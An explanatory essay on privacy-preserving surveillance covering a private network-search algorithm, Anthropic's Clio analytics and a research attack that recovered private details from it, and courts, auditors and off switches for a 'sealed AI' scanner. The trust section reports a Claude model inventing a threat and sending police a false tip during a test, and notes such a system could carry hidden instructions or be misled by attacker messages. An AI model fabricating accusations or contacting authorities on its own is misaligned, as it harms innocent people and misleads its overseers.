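Even a list of confirmed terrorists can reveal something about innocent people. If the police trace one terrorist to another through a mutual friend, an observer might work out whom the friend knows. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that limits what such a list reveals about innocent people.

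In this model, everyone in a network is either a target or protected. The agency can see who is in contact with whom, but it must investigate a person to learn whether they are a target, and it can carry out only a limited number of investigations. It starts with a known target and investigates the people around that person, prioritizing those with the closest links to targets it has already found. When it has found a whole connected group of targets, it looks for another group elsewhere in the network. At this stage, the software adds random noise to its measure of closeness so that no protected person's contacts have much influence on where the agency looks next.

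The guarantee compares the real network with one in which a single protected person, say Alice, has completely different contacts. For any possible result of the search:

chance with Alice's real contacts ≤ e^ε × chance with any other contacts

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the experiments, ε was (k − 1)/20 for a search that found k separate groups of targets. For five groups, e^ε is about 1.22. Suppose Alice would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering some harm from the published list if her contacts were different. With her real contacts, that chance could be at most 1.22 in 1,000. The multiplier e^ε stayed below 2 in all the experiments.

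Kearns and colleagues tested the search on networks of scientific co-authors and film co-stars, with artificially chosen targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search, which adds noise, found almost as many as the ordinary one. When there were several medium-sized groups, it fell further behind. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets and mostly investigated innocent people. Lone attackers are closest to this last case, so a search through contacts would probably miss many of them with or without privacy protection.

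The guarantee covers only what outsiders can infer from the list of targets. The agency still sees the whole network, and the people it investigates still lose their privacy. The researchers point out that an agency could satisfy the guarantee by investigating the entire population, because the result would then not depend on anyone's contacts. They also assume that investigations never reach the wrong conclusion and that nobody notices them. A wrongful arrest or a police visit that the neighbours can see would violate these assumptions.

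### How Anthropic studies conversations it does not read

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that an AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see, for example, what share of users want help with computer code, but they do not see the conversations.

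The system costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test, it sorted 94 per cent of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations into the right categories. An audit of its results from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

Clio is much better at finding trends than individuals. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse and cannot determine what a user intends. It would therefore be a poor tool for finding someone planning a school shooting. But it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, whose conversations looked harmless individually.

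For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues disclose this, and staff review the evidence before acting against a user. But the practice shows how easily an operator can turn a system for studying a population into a tool for identifying individuals.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes studies by three research groups, each using roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the grouped results, which protected users but made mistakes hard to catch, because nobody could check a misleading category against the conversations behind it.

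According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of the system and recovered private details from up to 65 per cent of artificial medical conversations. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but extremely difficult against the real system. The disagreement matters more for a government system, because a hostile state would have far more reason to attack it than a curious outsider would.

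### Changing the rules in secret

A government could promise to look for bombs and later tell its sealed AI to look for organisers of strikes. Outsiders would still see an encrypted system that reported only a few people. Xinjiang's police could likewise expand their list of forbidden files without telling the people whose phones they searched.

Garfinkel replies that cryptography can reveal such a change. He cites work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could have a court approve a rule, then, without revealing the rule to criminals, prove that each search followed it. This would expose an unapproved change, but it could not show that the approved rule was fair. If the rule is an AI model with billions of internal numbers, even the judge who approved it may not know what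 it will flag.

A limit on searches protects no one if a compliant court sets it so high that agencies may decrypt every record. Feigenbaum and Ford, two of the designers of the bank-robbery protocol, respond to critics who raise this objection in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*. They accept that surveillance often works this way now but deny that it has to. They hope agencies will eventually want tools that independent experts have examined and that produce evidence courts will accept. American agencies have little reason to wait for such tools while they can buy similar data without a warrant.

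### False flags and accurate detectors

Encryption hides the data of people the system does not flag, but it does not make the flags more accurate. At the error rates in the earlier example of a country of 300 million people, a sealed AI would keep nearly everyone's data private but still report about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. The dog in Garfinkel's example protects privacy completely only if, as he assumes, it never barks at a harmless bag.

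Privacy controls can make a mistake harder to correct by hiding evidence that would clear someone, such as the messages to a doctor that explained the San Francisco father's photographs. Drexler's plan to release more information as the evidence grows stronger would help the police build a case, but it should also let a reviewer see evidence that would clear the suspect.

Even with a detector that never made mistakes, officers could still single out one neighbourhood. In 1984 Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court imagined a device that "would detect instantaneously whether the person is carrying cocaine", and asked whether officers would use such methods randomly or selectively. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that searches that scan many people but report only offenders are reasonable only if the authorities apply them evenly. It would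 also permit an arrest only for conduct bad enough to justify prison, which would rule out a sealed AI that reported every seat belt violation, however accurately.

### An excuse to collect more

Some privacy researchers refuse to work on these designs because officials could use them to justify surveillance they would otherwise have to abandon. A minister could cite the bank-robbery protocol as proof that mass surveillance is harmless, although it solves only one narrow problem. Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable concern. They also worry that these designs could hinder a possible future move to phone networks that don't keep detailed records of who called whom. Police who depended on those records would have a reason to oppose the change, and a private way to search them would weaken the case for it.

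They answer that governments already collect such data in readable form and will keep doing so because voters want them to catch criminals. They propose starting with searches that agencies already run routinely. This argument is persuasive when a private search replaces an ordinary one, as it could have done in the robbery case, but much less so for Drexler's sealed AI, which would need detailed data about people nobody has yet had reason to investigate. A law could separate the two cases by allowing private searches only of records the police could already obtain, and by banning the readable version.

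### Trusting the sealed system

Segal and colleagues' protocol performs one calculation that anyone can inspect. An AI that chooses which clues to follow is far harder to check. It may have learned a bias from its training data, somebody may have built in a hidden instruction, or an attacker may write messages to mislead it. It could also invent a threat, as a Claude model did when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during a test. Sealing the system would prevent most people from seeing the data, but it would also hide many of these problems.

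Drexler acknowledges that large systems would be complex, could fail or be attacked, and would have to earn the public's trust. He suggests that the more openly people design and run them, the easier they will be to trust. Outside experts could study the software and test it on invented plots and innocent conversations before it read any real data. A tight limit on the AI's reports would contain some of the damage from a failure or attack. If the AI could send only 100 short reports a year, it could not leak a whole population's messages through them, although 100 false accusations would still be serious.

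A sealed AI is also physically vulnerable, because it has to read its data somewhere and an intruder might find everything in one place. In the bank-robbery design, by contrast, nobody has to gather the phone numbers in readable form outside the companies that already have them. Keeping a sealed AI's records with separate companies, and sending it only what it needs for each step, would reduce the risk, but the AI would work more slowly and detect less.

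### Courts, auditors, remedies and an off switch

All these designs depend on institutions that software cannot supply. A court that holds one of the keys must be able to refuse without losing its budget or its judges. In the bank-robbery protocol, the court can see the number of matches before any names are revealed. If the police expected to find one robber and the search produced 400 phones, the judge could block decryption and ask for a narrower search. A judge who never refuses provides no protection, so the public should know how many searches the courts approve, narrow and reject.

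Besides reading the log, auditors need to know which model is running, add test cases without warning the operators, and follow a sample of flags to their outcome. With the log alone, they could confirm that every search had the right signatures and never discover that most of the people flagged were innocent. The board that reviewed the NSA's phone records relied on classified details to judge their value. Several auditors could share this work so that none of them had access to everything.

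People whom the system wrongly flags need to find out and have a way to respond. Feigenbaum and Ford want a time limit on the secrecy of every warrant, after which the target learns of it. Segal and colleagues would require agencies to delete information about contacts they have cleared. A fair system would also compensate people for wrongful searches or arrests and correct the records of every organisation that received the flag, because someone who lost a job over a secret report gains little if only the police delete it.

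Finally, somebody outside the agency must be able to switch the system off. Key-holders can do this by withholding or destroying their keys, which is harder to ignore than a critical report. Lawmakers could also make the keys expire every year unless parliament renewed them, so that the system would end if it lost support. But a government that controlled parliament could renew the keys indefinitely, and a government that had secretly kept a readable copy of the data would not need them.
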